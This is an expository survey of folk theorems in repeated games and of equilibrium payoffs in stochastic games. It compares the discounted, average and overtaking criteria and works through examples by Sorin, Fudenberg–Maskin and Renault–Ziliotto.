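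A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Holding a deviator to the minmax level may hurt the punishers too, but they never have to do it if no one deviates. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those that only a deviation could produce. Permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this requirement because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Friedman used the same method to support any feasible vector that gives everyone strictly more than some one-shot equilibrium, provided γ is close enough to 1.

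Under discounting, a strategy profile is subgame perfect if no player can gain, after any history, by changing one action and then returning to the prescribed strategy, because longer deviations are then unprofitable too. This test fails under the average. Unconditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes the test because a single defection leaves the player's average at 3, but always defecting raises that average to 5.

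Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, proved in the 1970s that under the average criterion, every finite game has the same equilibrium payoffs with subgame perfection as without it. The players punish a deviator for a limited time and then return to the original plan. In the version that Sorin presents, a punishment that starts at stage n lasts until the deviator's average is within 1/n of the original payoff. The punishers may suffer at each of those stages, but finitely many bad stages do not lower their long-run average, so they have no reason to refuse.

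Under discounting the bad stages count, and the punishers need a reason to accept them. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate the difficulty with a game in which each player can be mild or harsh:

| | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Harsh | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

The minmax level is 0, because the best reply to Harsh is Mild, which yields 0. Suppose a public lottery selects (Mild, Mild) with probability 0.55 and (Harsh, Harsh) with probability 0.45, so each player expects 0.1 per stage. A player who plays Mild when the lottery selects Harsh gains 1. If the other player then punishes with Harsh, the deviator gets 0 per stage but the punisher gets −2.

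With almost no discounting, this punishment must last at least 10 stages to cancel the gain. The threat that keeps the punisher from refusing to punish must last 219 stages, the threat that enforces that one must last 4,608, and each further threat must last about 21 times as long as the one before. Without discounting, these lengths are not a problem, because every punishment is finite. With discounting, a player will accept 219 stages of −2 only if γ is above about 0.9998, even if refusing leads to 0 forever after. For 4,608 stages, γ must be above about 0.99999, and because the threats keep getting longer, no γ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

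With two players, the solution is to punish both. After any deviation, both play Harsh for a set number of stages, and a further deviation restarts the punishment. One stage is enough here. A player who deviates gains 1 now but loses 1.1 at the next stage, getting −1 instead of an expected 0.1. A player who refuses to punish faces the same trade-off, so the profile is subgame-perfect if γ is at least 10/11. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this method works in every two-player game, for every feasible vector strictly above the minmax levels.

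### Rewards for the punishers

With three or more players, there may be no way for all of them to hold each other to their minmax levels at once. Fudenberg and Maskin reward the punishers instead:

1. The players follow the target actions until someone, say player i, deviates.
2. The others hold player i to the minmax level for a fixed number of stages.
3. Everyone then moves to a permanent phase, in which each punisher gets slightly more than in the phase that would follow that punisher's own deviation.

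A deviation during the punishment or the final phase starts a new punishment against the new deviator. If the punishment lasts m stages, the punishers' losses have a weight of 1 − γᵐ, which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The reward that follows lasts forever, so even a small one is enough to make patient players carry out the punishment.

Suppose that, measured from the minmax level, player i can get at most b in one stage and gets x per stage after the punishment. Then the punishment length m must be greater than b/x − 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, b is 4 and x is 2, so m must be greater than 1, and a single stage of punishment is just too short.

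Punishers may also have to randomise to hold a deviator to the minmax level, which they will do only if they are indifferent between the actions they randomise over. Under the average-reward criterion they are indifferent, because their rewards during a finite punishment don't affect their long-run average. Under discounting, later play must compensate them for any difference in reward between those actions.

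Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, compensate the punisher for taking a less rewarding action by making the chance of a better final phase depend on which action it takes. Suppose one action gives the punisher 1 less than another, and the better phase gives 0.1 more per stage. The less rewarding action must then raise the chance of the better phase by about 0.1 at γ = 0.99, and by about 0.01 at γ = 0.999. Because this increase depends on γ, mixed actions are difficult to enforce when one profile has to work for a range of discount factors, as *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) finds.

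To make it possible to reward one player without rewarding the others, Fudenberg and Maskin require the set of feasible payoff vectors to have n dimensions when there are n players. With three players, the set must be a solid, not a flat figure or a line. Under this condition, every feasible vector strictly above the minmax levels is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff for γ close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, give conditions under which the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs are identical at every γ above some threshold below 1.

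### Three players with identical payoffs

The dimension condition fails in another of the games that Fudenberg and Maskin study. Each of three players chooses A or B. All three get 1 if their choices match, and 0 otherwise. The feasible vectors form a line segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The minmax level is 0, because any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions.

For every γ below 1, however, each subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a payoff of at least 1/4. Each of the three players chooses one of the actions, A or B, with probability at least 1/2, and for two of them this must be the same action. The third player can match them and get at least 1/4 at the current stage.

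Let w be the lowest subgame-perfect payoff, or the lower limit of these payoffs if there is no lowest one. After deviating, a player still gets at least w from the next stage onwards, because later play must also be subgame-perfect. No equilibrium can therefore pay less than (1 − γ)/4 + γw, and so

w ≥ (1 − γ)/4 + γw

Subtracting γw and dividing by 1 − γ gives w ≥ 1/4. The players can get exactly 1/4 by choosing A or B with equal probability at every stage. At γ = 1 the inequality becomes w ≥ w, which is true for every w.

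The average does support a payoff of 0, as Fudenberg and Maskin note. In one equilibrium that yields it, players 1 and 2 always choose A, and player 3 always chooses B. Only player 3 can gain by deviating. If player 3 chooses A at stage n, player 2 switches to B for the next n stages, whatever anyone does in that time, and then returns to A. Player 3 gets nothing during the punishment, so the kth gain comes at stage 2ᵏ − 1 at the earliest. Player 3 can therefore gain at most 19 times in the first million stages, and the long-run average is 0.

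While player 2 chooses B, player 1 could also switch to B and get 1 at every stage. The punishment ends after n stages, so switching does not raise player 1's average either. Under discounting, the switch is worth 1 − γⁿ, which is close to 1 when n is large, however patient player 1 is. The punishers have the same payoffs as the deviator, so the other players cannot reward them for not switching without also rewarding the deviator.

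A Nash equilibrium can still give a reward close to 0 when γ is close to 1. It can rely on a threat that if one player deviates, the other two will mismatch forever, even though at least one player would want to abandon that punishment.

### Weaker conditions and the general case

Abreu and colleagues prove the discounted folk theorem under a weaker condition than full dimension, which is that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one player's are a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's. Such players rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way, so nobody can reward one and punish the other. The condition is also necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at once.

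When only two of three players have equivalent payoffs, those two players' subgame-perfect payoffs can still all stay above their minmax level. In a game by Benoît and Krishna that Sorin describes, players 2 and 3 have the same payoffs and a minmax level of 0. At every stage, one of them can get at least 1/2 by deviating, so their subgame-perfect payoffs never fall below 1/2.

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, handled the remaining games by replacing the ordinary minmax level with an effective minmax level instead of restricting the payoffs. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, define this level as the lowest payoff a player gets when either that player or any one player with equivalent payoffs responds as well as possible. If no other player has equivalent payoffs, it equals the ordinary minmax level. In the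 matching game it is 1/4, because the best of the three possible deviations always yields at least that much.

Every discounted subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least their effective minmax payoff, and patient players can support every feasible payoff vector that gives each of them strictly more. *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extends this result to games in which players need not move simultaneously.

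| Result | Score | Equilibrium | Feasible vectors supported | Condition on the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original folk theorem | average | Nash | at or above the minmax levels | none |
| Aumann–Shapley and Rubinstein | average | subgame-perfect | at or above the minmax levels | none |
| Discounted Nash version | γ close to 1 | Nash | strictly above the minmax levels | none |
| Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) | γ close to 1 | subgame-perfect | strictly above the minmax levels | two players, or full dimension |
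| Abreu and colleagues | γ close to 1 | subgame-perfect | strictly above the minmax levels | no two players with equivalent payoffs |
| Wen (1994) | γ close to 1 | subgame-perfect | strictly above the effective minmax levels | none |

The discounted results in the table also assume that γ stays constant. Benoît and Krishna consider discount factors that start near 1 and slowly fall towards 1/2, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If defecting against a cooperator pays 5, the players cannot sustain cooperation late in the game, so they cannot sustain it in earlier stages either, back to the first, however slowly the discount factor falls. If it pays 4, a discount factor just above 1/2 is enough to sustain cooperation, and the folk theorem holds.

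### The overtaking criterion

Rubinstein also studied a third way of comparing streams, the overtaking criterion, which treats all stages equally but still counts finite gains. A player prefers one stream to another if the first stream's running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. The player therefore values an extra reward of 1 at the first stage, even though it does not change the average. Unlike a player with γ below 1, this player does not mind waiting for a reward of the same size.

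In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one stage of punishment, a deviator's total is ahead by 2 after the defection and level again one stage later. Because the lead never lasts, the profile is an equilibrium under the overtaking criterion, as it is under the average. In the example with a million wasted stages, player 1 can gain a permanent lead of a million by defecting, so that profile is not an equilibrium under overtaking.

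| Profile or outcome | Average | Overtaking | γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with one stage of punishment | equilibrium | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a million wasted stages | equilibrium | not an equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| Matching game, choices never match | subgame-perfect | impossible in equilibrium | impossible in equilibrium |
| Matching game, choices match at one stage in ten | subgame-perfect | subgame-perfect | not subgame-perfect |

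The last two rows show what suitable strategies can support. If the choices never match, some player can get a permanent lead by matching once, and no later punishment can push the payoff below 0. If the choices match at one stage in ten, the players have payoffs that punishment can take away. Longer and longer punishments can then deter each refusal to punish, because without discounting a long enough punishment outweighs any finite gain.

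### When players cannot see each other's actions

The folk theorems above assume that every player sees the others' actions. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, study partners who see only a random result of their joint effort. For every γ below 1, all equilibria fall short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however close γ is to 1. Without discounting, the partners can reach every efficient payoff vector that gives both of them more than the one-shot equilibrium.

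Sorin explains the inefficiency under discounting. The partners have a reason to work only if they expect a better future after a good result than after a bad one. Bad results sometimes occur even when both work, so the partners sometimes end up with the worse future. Under the average, they can judge each other on long records. By the law of large numbers, persistent shirking eventually shows up in the results, while occasional shirking does not raise anyone's average. Under discounting, a partner may gain by changing behaviour partway through a record, depending on the results so far.

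Hidden actions do not always cause this gap. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin found conditions on the signals under which the discounted equilibrium payoffs again converge to the full set of feasible vectors at or above the minmax levels. Their result requires a dimension condition even with two players.

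## Can the two criteria give equilibrium payoffs that have nothing in common?

In general stochastic games, the two sets of equilibrium payoffs can both be non-empty and have no payoff in common. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) contrasts this with games that have only one state. In those games the two sets always overlap, because playing a one-shot equilibrium at every stage is an equilibrium under both criteria.

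The example comes from Sorin (1986), *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*. It has two players with two actions each, and only one state in which they have a decision to make. Discounted equilibrium payoffs are bounded, so they converge along some sequence of discount factors approaching 1. In zero-sum games the limit is the value of the undiscounted game. In Sorin's game, however, the limit is not an equilibrium payoff of the undiscounted game. This refutes the natural conjecture that the zero-sum result extends to other games, which would also have proved that an undiscounted equilibrium payoff exists in those games.

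### The game

At each stage player 1 stops or continues, while player 2 chooses Left or Right. Once player 1 stops, the rewards never change.

| Player 1's action | Against Left | Against Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1, 0 forever | 0, 2 forever |
| Continue | 0, 1, play goes on | 1, 0, play goes on |

For player 1, this is the Big Match with the columns swapped. Player 1 wants to stop against Left and continue against Right, and player 2 wants player 1 to do the opposite. The two rewards add up to 1 unless player 1 stops against Right, so only then can the players get more than 1 between them.

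Player 1's minmax level is 1/2, as in the Big Match. To find player 2's level, suppose player 2 chooses Left with probability t at every stage. Player 2 then expects t per stage while play continues and 2(1 − t) once player 1 stops. These are equal at t = 2/3, so player 2 can guarantee 2/3. Player 1 can hold player 2 to exactly 2/3 in every discounted game. Under the average criterion, player 1 can hold player 2 arbitrarily close to 2/3 with a history-dependent strategy like the one for the Big Match.

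### Why discounting leaves a single equilibrium payoff

For any γ below 1, no equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax level, so we only need to show that none gives more.

We begin with player 2. Let w be player 2's highest equilibrium payoff, and take an equilibrium that yields it. At the first stage, player 1 stops with probability s and player 2 chooses Left with probability t. Neither player can choose one action for certain:

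1. If player 1 stopped for certain, player 2 would choose Right and player 1 would get 0.
2. If player 2 chose Left for certain, player 1 would stop at once to get 1 forever, and player 2 would get 0.
3. If player 1 continued for certain, player 2 would still choose Right with positive probability, by step 2, and Right pays player 2 nothing at this stage. So w would be γ times player 2's payoff from the next stage onwards. But play from then on is also an equilibrium, which gives player 2 at most w, and w cannot be at most γw because it is positive.
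4. If player 2 chose Right for certain, stopping would give player 1 nothing, so player 1 would continue for certain, which step 3 rules out.

Both players therefore randomise, and player 2 must be indifferent between Left and Right. Let w_L and w_R be player 2's payoffs from the next stage onwards if player 1 continues against Left or Right. Then

w = (1 − s)[(1 − γ) + γw_L] = 2s + (1 − s)γw_R

Both of these histories have positive probability, so an equilibrium must follow each of them, and neither w_L nor w_R can exceed w. This gives two inequalities:

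w ≤ (1 − s)[(1 − γ) + γw]

w ≤ 2s + (1 − s)γw

A high w requires player 1 to stop rarely, by the first inequality, but also to stop often, by the second. Eliminating s leaves

3(1 − γ)w ≤ 2(1 − γ)

and so w is at most 2/3. At γ = 1 the last inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 and puts no limit on w.

Now let u be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff. Both players must again randomise at the first stage. Steps 1, 2 and 4 still apply, and so does step 3, because player 2 gets exactly 2/3 in every equilibrium and 2/3 ≠ γ · 2/3. Stopping gives player 1 an expected payoff of t, so u = t. Continuing gives at most γu + (1 − t)(1 − γ), because player 1 gets a positive payoff at this stage only if player 2 plays Right. Since player 1 is indifferent between stopping and continuing, (1 − γ)u ≤ (1 − γ)(1 − u), so u ≤ 1/2.

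The only equilibrium payoff is therefore (1/2, 2/3). Player 2 mixes evenly, since t = u = 1/2. Substituting 2/3 for player 2's payoffs in the indifference condition gives

s = (1 − γ)/(3 − γ)

which is λ/(λ + 2) in terms of the discount rate. The same probabilities apply at every later stage, because play after each continuation is again an equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore stationary, and there is no other.

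Player 1 stops with probability 0.048 at each stage when γ = 0.9 and 0.005 when γ = 0.99. Greater patience does not improve the outcome, because player 1 also waits longer. At every γ, the stages before the stop have an expected 2/3 of the total discount weight. Player 2 averages 1/2 during those stages and expects 1 from the stop onward, which gives 2/3 overall.

The payoff (1/2, 2/3) is also the only equilibrium payoff in every game with a fixed number of stages. With one stage, player 1 stops with probability 1/3 and player 2 plays each action with probability 1/2. If (1/2, 2/3) is the only equilibrium payoff with T − 1 stages left, the indifference conditions give the same payoff with T stages left. Player 1 then stops with probability 1/(2T + 1), which is 1/21 with ten stages left.

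### Uniform equilibrium payoffs

The undiscounted game needs a definition that allows small gains from deviating, because even in the Big Match player 1 has no exactly optimal strategy. A payoff vector g is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε above 0, there is a single strategy profile with two properties at every γ close enough to 1 and in every sufficiently long finite game:

- each player i gets at least gᵢ − ε if everyone follows the profile
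- no player i can get more than gᵢ + ε by deviating alone.

Solan uses this definition in *Uniform Equilibrium*. Under it, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, and the strategy profile may depend on ε but not on γ or the number of stages. Solan and Vohra (1999), in *Correlated Equilibrium, Public Signalling and Absorbing Games*, call uniform ε-equilibrium the strongest of the many ways to define equilibrium without discounting.

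Sorin's definition and the one in Vieille's *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* refer only to long finite games. Vieille adds that a profile that meets the definition is a 2ε-equilibrium of every discounted game with γ close enough to 1, since a discounted score is a weighted mean of T-stage averages.

### Without discounting, play must stop

Sorin proves that the uniform equilibrium payoffs of this game are exactly the points on the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). These are the points (a, 2(1 − a)) with 1/2 ≤ a ≤ 2/3.

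To see why there are no others, suppose that in some ε-equilibrium play goes on forever with probability p. If player 1 has not stopped by a late enough stage, player 1 almost certainly never will. From then on, the two players' rewards add up to about 1 per stage. But their minmax levels add up to 7/6, so at least one player expects to fall short of their minmax level by about 1/12 or more. That player could deviate at this point and secure the minmax level instead. Measured from the start of the game, the gain is at least about p/12, so p can be at most about 12ε.

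As ε shrinks, play therefore stops with probability approaching 1. The stages before it stops have no weight in the long-run average, so the payoffs approach a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 2). The segment consists of the mixtures that give both players at least their minmax levels.

This argument does not carry over to discounting. Play also stops with probability 1 in the discounted equilibrium, but the stages before it stops carry 2/3 of the total weight. At each of those stages, both players expect their minmax levels, so neither has a reason to deviate.

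### How the players reach the segment

To get (a, 2(1 − a)), player 2 chooses Left with probability a at every stage. Player 1 uses a version of the Big Match strategy, with a running balance

B = M + an − L

where M is a large number and L counts the Lefts in the first n stages. At the next stage player 1 stops with probability 1/B², or for certain if B is at most 1. Each Left lowers the balance by 1 − a, and each Right raises it by a.

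If both players follow these strategies, the balance fluctuates with no tendency to rise or fall until play stops, which happens with probability 1. At that stage Player 2 chooses Left with probability a, so the expected rewards from then on are a and 2(1 − a).

Player 1 has no better reply. Stopping at any stage yields a, and continuing yields 1 − a per stage, which is at most a because a is at least 1/2.

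Player 2 might try to be on Right when player 1 stops, or to collect rewards on Left while play goes on. The balance limits both:

- Whatever player 2 does, the probability that play has stopped on Right is at most 1 − a times the probability that it has stopped at all, plus 1/M.
- While play goes on, the number of Lefts exceeds a times the number of stages by at most M.

To prove the first bound, we count a stop on Left as 1 − a, a stop on Right as −a, and an unfinished game as −1/B. Because player 1 stops with probability 1/B², neither Left nor Right can lower the expected count, which starts at −1/M. The second bound holds because player 1 stops for certain once the balance falls to 1.

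Stopping is therefore worth at most 2(1 − a) + 2/M to player 2. Continuing is worth at most a per stage, apart from a total of M, and a is no more than 2(1 − a) because a is at most 2/3. Over T stages, player 2's expected average is at most

2(1 − a) + 2/M + M/T

whatever player 2 does. A large M, followed by a much larger T, makes the possible gain as small as we like.

Player 1 uses the strategy that secures player 1 a payoff of nearly 1/2 when a = 1/2, and the strategy that holds player 2's payoff to nearly 2/3 when a = 2/3.

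Player 1 has to keep track of the past for this to work, as in the Big Match. Thuijsman explains that no stationary strategy of player 1 can be part of an ε-equilibrium for small ε, because player 2's best reply leaves player 1 with 0, although player 1 could secure nearly 1/2.

Every point of the segment is at least as good for both players as (1/2, 2/3), and better for at least one of them. Player 2 gains 1/3 at (1/2, 1) and player 1 gains 1/6 at (2/3, 2/3), in each case with no change in the other player's payoff.

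### How both results can be true

By definition, a uniform equilibrium payoff is an approximate equilibrium payoff of the discounted game for all γ close to 1. So every point on the segment is an approximate equilibrium payoff of these discounted games, even though their only exact equilibrium payoff, (1/2, 2/3), is about 0.15 away from the segment.

With a = 1/2 and M = 100, player 1 stops at stage 13,333 on average. At γ = 0.999999, player 2 gets at least 0.993 by following the profile and at most 1.021 by deviating. Player 1 gets exactly 1/2 whatever player 1 does, because player 2 mixes evenly. The profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.027 at this γ and every higher one. The exact equilibrium at γ = 0.999999 gives player 2 only 0.667.

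What matters is whether ε goes to 0 before or after γ goes to 1:

- If γ stays fixed and ε tends to 0, the ε-equilibrium payoffs shrink to the single point (1/2, 2/3).
- If ε stays fixed and γ tends to 1, payoffs close to every point of the segment remain ε-equilibrium payoffs.

The proof for discounted games shows how little tolerance is needed to break it. Suppose that each of the two inequalities for w could fail by a small amount η. Eliminating s would then give only

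w ≤ 2/3 + η(3 − γ)/(3(1 − γ))

For γ = 0.99, η = 0.005 is enough to allow w = 1. The argument relies on differences of order 1 − γ between one stage and the next, so players must respond to gains that shrink to zero as they become more patient.

Discounted equilibria can still help us study the undiscounted game despite this gap. *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States* (Vrieze and Thuijsman, 1989) constructs undiscounted ε-equilibria from limits of discounted equilibrium strategies, even though the payoffs need not agree.

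### A stronger equilibrium concept does not help

Sorin points out that the two criteria would still share no equilibrium payoff under a stricter equilibrium concept, such as subgame perfection, which game theorists often use to rule out unwanted equilibria. A stricter concept can only remove payoffs from each set, and the two sets already have none in common. The discounted game also has only one equilibrium, which is already subgame-perfect because both players randomise at every stage, so every history before the stop can occur.

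A weaker concept can close the gap, as ε-equilibrium does, but then the discounted game no longer has a single prediction.

### Which prediction fits which players?

The payoff (1/2, 2/3) suits players who know γ exactly, know that the other player knows it, and act on any gain, however small. Even for them, the equilibrium is odd because its strategies produce the minmax payoffs without guaranteeing them, a feature Sorin traces to earlier work by Aumann and Maschler. Player 2's even mixing guarantees player 2 only 1/2, the payoff if player 1 never stops. Player 1's equilibrium strategy guarantees player 1 only 1/3, the payoff if player 2 always chooses Left.

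Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by stopping with the Big Match probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), and player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing Left with probability 2/3. If both do so, they still get 1/2 and 2/3. It is therefore unclear why they would choose the equilibrium strategies, which give them no more and could give them less.

The exact equilibrium is much less plausible if the players are unsure about γ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* describes common knowledge of the exact discount factor as a strong assumption, and Solan and Solan (2018), in *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems*, object that discounted equilibrium strategies are not robust because they depend on that factor. In Sorin's game the dependence is severe. Suppose the players use the equilibrium strategies for γ = 0.99:

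| True discount factor | Player 2's payoff from following the profile | Player 2's best reply | Payoff from the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | always Left | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | any strategy | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.92 | always Right | 1.67 |

No profile is an exact equilibrium at two different discount factors, because player 1's stopping probability changes with γ. Players who want one profile for a range of high discount factors must therefore accept an approximate equilibrium. Neyman makes the more general point that exact optimisation across a range of possible time preferences is typically impossible. In this game, if the tolerance is small and the range extends to 1, the payoffs must be close to the segment.

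How much the tolerance matters depends on how the players measure their gains. At γ = 0.999999, a gain of 0.027 in the normalised score equals a gain of 27,000 in the raw discounted sum. A player 2 who knows γ and cares about total reward may well want to pursue that gain, but one who compares rewards per stage could reasonably ignore it.

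## Do discounted equilibrium payoffs settle down as players become more patient?

Sorin's game has the same single equilibrium payoff at every γ below 1, so its discounted equilibrium payoffs converge as γ approaches 1, but the limit is not an undiscounted equilibrium payoff. In some other finite games, the discounted equilibrium payoffs do not converge. The payoffs of stationary equilibria always converge, but the full set of equilibrium payoffs can keep switching between a single point and a line segment as γ approaches 1.

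Two sets of payoff vectors are within ε of each other if every point of each set is within ε of some point of the other. The set of equilibrium payoffs converges to a limit set if, for every ε above 0, the two sets are within ε of each other at every γ close enough to 1.

### Stationary equilibria

Renault and Ziliotto, in *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games*, prove that the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs converges in every finite game. The proof extends Bewley and Kohlberg's method for zero-sum values. A stationary profile is a finite list of probabilities, one for each player, state and action. Add each player's score from each state, and the list describes an equilibrium exactly when

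- the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1 in each state
- each score equals (1 − γ) times the expected current reward plus γ times the expected score from the next state
- no player can raise that total by switching to another action in any state.

These are finitely many polynomial conditions and, as in the zero-sum case, we can eliminate the probabilities to get conditions on γ and the scores alone. For any payoff vector z, the distance from z to the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs at γ is bounded and also satisfies polynomial conditions, so it has a limit as γ approaches 1. Since this is true for every z, the sets converge.

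The argument works for any number of players. It also lets us pick one subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff for each γ so that the chosen payoffs converge. But the limit set may contain only a small part of the payoffs that patient players can achieve. In a game with one state, a stationary equilibrium repeats a one-shot equilibrium, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the limit set contains only the payoff from mutual defection.

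A history-dependent profile is an infinite list of probabilities, and a finite list of polynomial conditions may no longer describe the equilibria.

### A game with seven states

Renault and Ziliotto give the first examples of finite games in which the full set of discounted equilibrium payoffs does not converge. One example has seven states, four of which are absorbing. Play starts in state 1, where only player 1 has a real choice, while only player 2 has one in state 2.

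| State | Choice | Rewards now | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 exits | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 forever |
| 1 | player 1 goes on | 1/2, 1/2 | state 2 |
| 2 | player 2 exits | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 forever |
| 2 | player 2 goes on | 1/2, 1/2 | state 3 |
| 3 | both wait | 1, 0 | state 3 again |
| 3 | both switch | 0, 1 | 0, 1 forever |
| 3 | only one switches | −1, −1 | −1, −1 forever |

Player 1 can always get 1/2 by exiting at once, so (1/2, 0) is an equilibrium payoff at every γ. To find any others, suppose play reaches state 3 with positive probability in some equilibrium. Player 2 could have exited in state 2 for 1/2 per stage, so player 2 must expect at least 1/2 from state 3 onwards. Player 1 must also expect at least 1/2 there, or else exiting in state 1 would have been better. The two rewards never add to more than 1, so each player must expect exactly 1/2.

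This leaves no room for a mismatch, which would bring the total below 1. At every stage in state 3, the players must therefore either both wait for certain or both switch for certain. If they wait N times and then switch, the normalised scores from state 3 are 1 − γᴺ for player 1 and γᴺ for player 2. Both equal 1/2 only if

γᴺ = 1/2

for some whole number N.

When such an N exists, waiting N times and then switching is an equilibrium from state 3, because any deviation there leads to −1 forever. Player 1 is then indifferent in state 1 and can go on with any probability, so the equilibrium payoffs fill the segment from (1/2, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). When no such N exists, player 1 exits at once and (1/2, 0) is the only equilibrium payoff. In both cases, requiring subgame perfection does not change the set of equilibrium payoffs.

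| γ | Best N | Scores from state 3 | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.522, 0.478 | (1/2, 0) only |
| 0.93303… | 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | the whole segment |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.50016, 0.49984 | (1/2, 0) only |
| 0.99309… | 100 | 0.5, 0.5 | the whole segment |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.50010, 0.49990 | (1/2, 0) only |
| 0.99931… | 1,000 | 0.5, 0.5 | the whole segment |

The discount factors that give the segment are 1/2 raised to the power 1/N. All of them except 1/2 are irrational, so every other rational γ gives the single point. Both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1, and the point and the segment are always 1/2 apart, so the set of equilibrium payoffs has no limit as γ approaches 1.

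The same thing happens in T-stage games scored by the average reward. If T is 10, the players can spend two stages reaching state 3, wait for four and switch for the last four, so each receives 1/2. If T is 11, nine stages remain in state 3 and the players cannot divide them equally. The equilibrium payoffs are the segment for every even T and the single point for every odd T from 3 onwards.

### What patient players would do in this game

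If the players wait 69 times at γ = 0.99, player 2's payoff is less than 0.0002 below 1/2. Players who ignore gains that small could still reach a payoff close to (1/2, 1/2). But the number of waits has to change with γ. With 69 waits at γ = 0.999, player 1 gets only 0.07 from state 3, because the switch comes early relative to the player's horizon.

A uniform equilibrium payoff requires a single profile that works for every γ close to 1, and Renault and Ziliotto note that (1/2, 0) is the only such payoff. Randomising over the date of the switch does not help. The risk of a mismatch is small only if, when the switch comes, both players almost certainly make it at the same stage. The long-run payoff from state 3 is then close to (1, 0) if they never switch and (0, 1) if they do, and in either case one player would rather have exited.

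*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* recommends (1/2, 0) as the prediction for very patient players. It is the only stationary equilibrium payoff. If we pick one equilibrium payoff for each γ and these payoffs converge as players become more patient, their limit must also be (1/2, 0). Continuing is also risky for player 1, who can secure 1/2 immediately and has almost no chance of getting more.

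### How a public coin toss removes the problem

Suppose both players see a fair coin toss when they reach state 3. After heads they wait forever, and after tails they switch at once. Each player then expects exactly 1/2 on reaching state 3, whatever γ is. The loser of the toss gets 0 forever but would get −1 by deviating. The set of equilibrium payoffs is now the whole segment at every γ between 0 and 1, and the same strategies also work without discounting.

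The toss must come after both players have given up their chance to exit. If they saw the result before the game started, player 1 would exit after tails. After heads, player 2 would exit in state 2, so player 1 would exit first. Renault and Ziliotto show that messages sent before the game starts, whether public or private, cannot make the set of equilibrium payoffs converge. Having one player toss a private coin and announce the result would not work either, because that player would always announce the result that was better for them.

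Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) proved that patient players do not need a public coin in a game with one state. They can switch back and forth between two outcomes to divide the rewards in almost any proportion. In state 3 the players can switch only once, so they have to get the right division from the timing of that switch.

### An example that survives small changes in the rewards

The oscillation in the seven-state example depends on the two exit payoffs adding up to exactly the total that the players can share in state 3. It would stop if each exit gave its player 0.49 forever, because for γ close to 1 there would always be some N that gives both players more than 0.49. It would also stop if each exit gave 0.51, because no N would give both players more than that.

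Renault and Ziliotto's other example does not have this weakness. It has one state in which the players have a decision to make. With one choice of the numbers that they allow, the rewards are:

| Player 1's action | Against Left | Against Right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0, 0, play goes on | −6, −6 forever |
| Settle | 1, 1 forever | 0, 0 forever |
| Claim | −6, −6 forever | 3, 0 forever |

In one equilibrium, player 1 settles at once against Left, and both players get 1. In others, the players choose Wait and Left for N stages and then Claim and Right, so player 1 gets 3γᴺ and player 2 gets 0. This is an equilibrium as long as 3γᴺ is at least 1, since otherwise player 1 would rather settle at the start.

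Player 2 can get a payoff strictly between 0 and 1 only if player 1 randomises between settling and waiting at the first stage. Player 1 will do that only if settling and waiting are equally good for them, which requires γᴺ = 1/3. At such a γ, the equilibrium payoffs include the whole segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). At every other γ, each equilibrium gives player 2 exactly 0 or exactly 1. There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise at the first stage, with payoff (0.3, 0). The segment appears at γ ≈ 0.896, where N is 10, and at γ ≈ 0.905, where N is 11, but at no γ in between.

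A small change in the rewards only moves these values. If player 1 gets 0.1 instead of 0 at each stage of waiting, the condition becomes γᴺ = 0.9/2.9, and the segment still appears and disappears repeatedly as γ approaches 1. Here a public lottery before the game starts does help, because it can select either immediate settlement or a wait that gives player 1 a payoff just above 1. The gaps between the resulting payoffs and the segment shrink to zero as γ approaches 1.

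In both examples, the set of equilibrium payoffs consists of points and line segments, so it has no interior. Renault and Ziliotto leave open whether payoff sets with an interior must converge.

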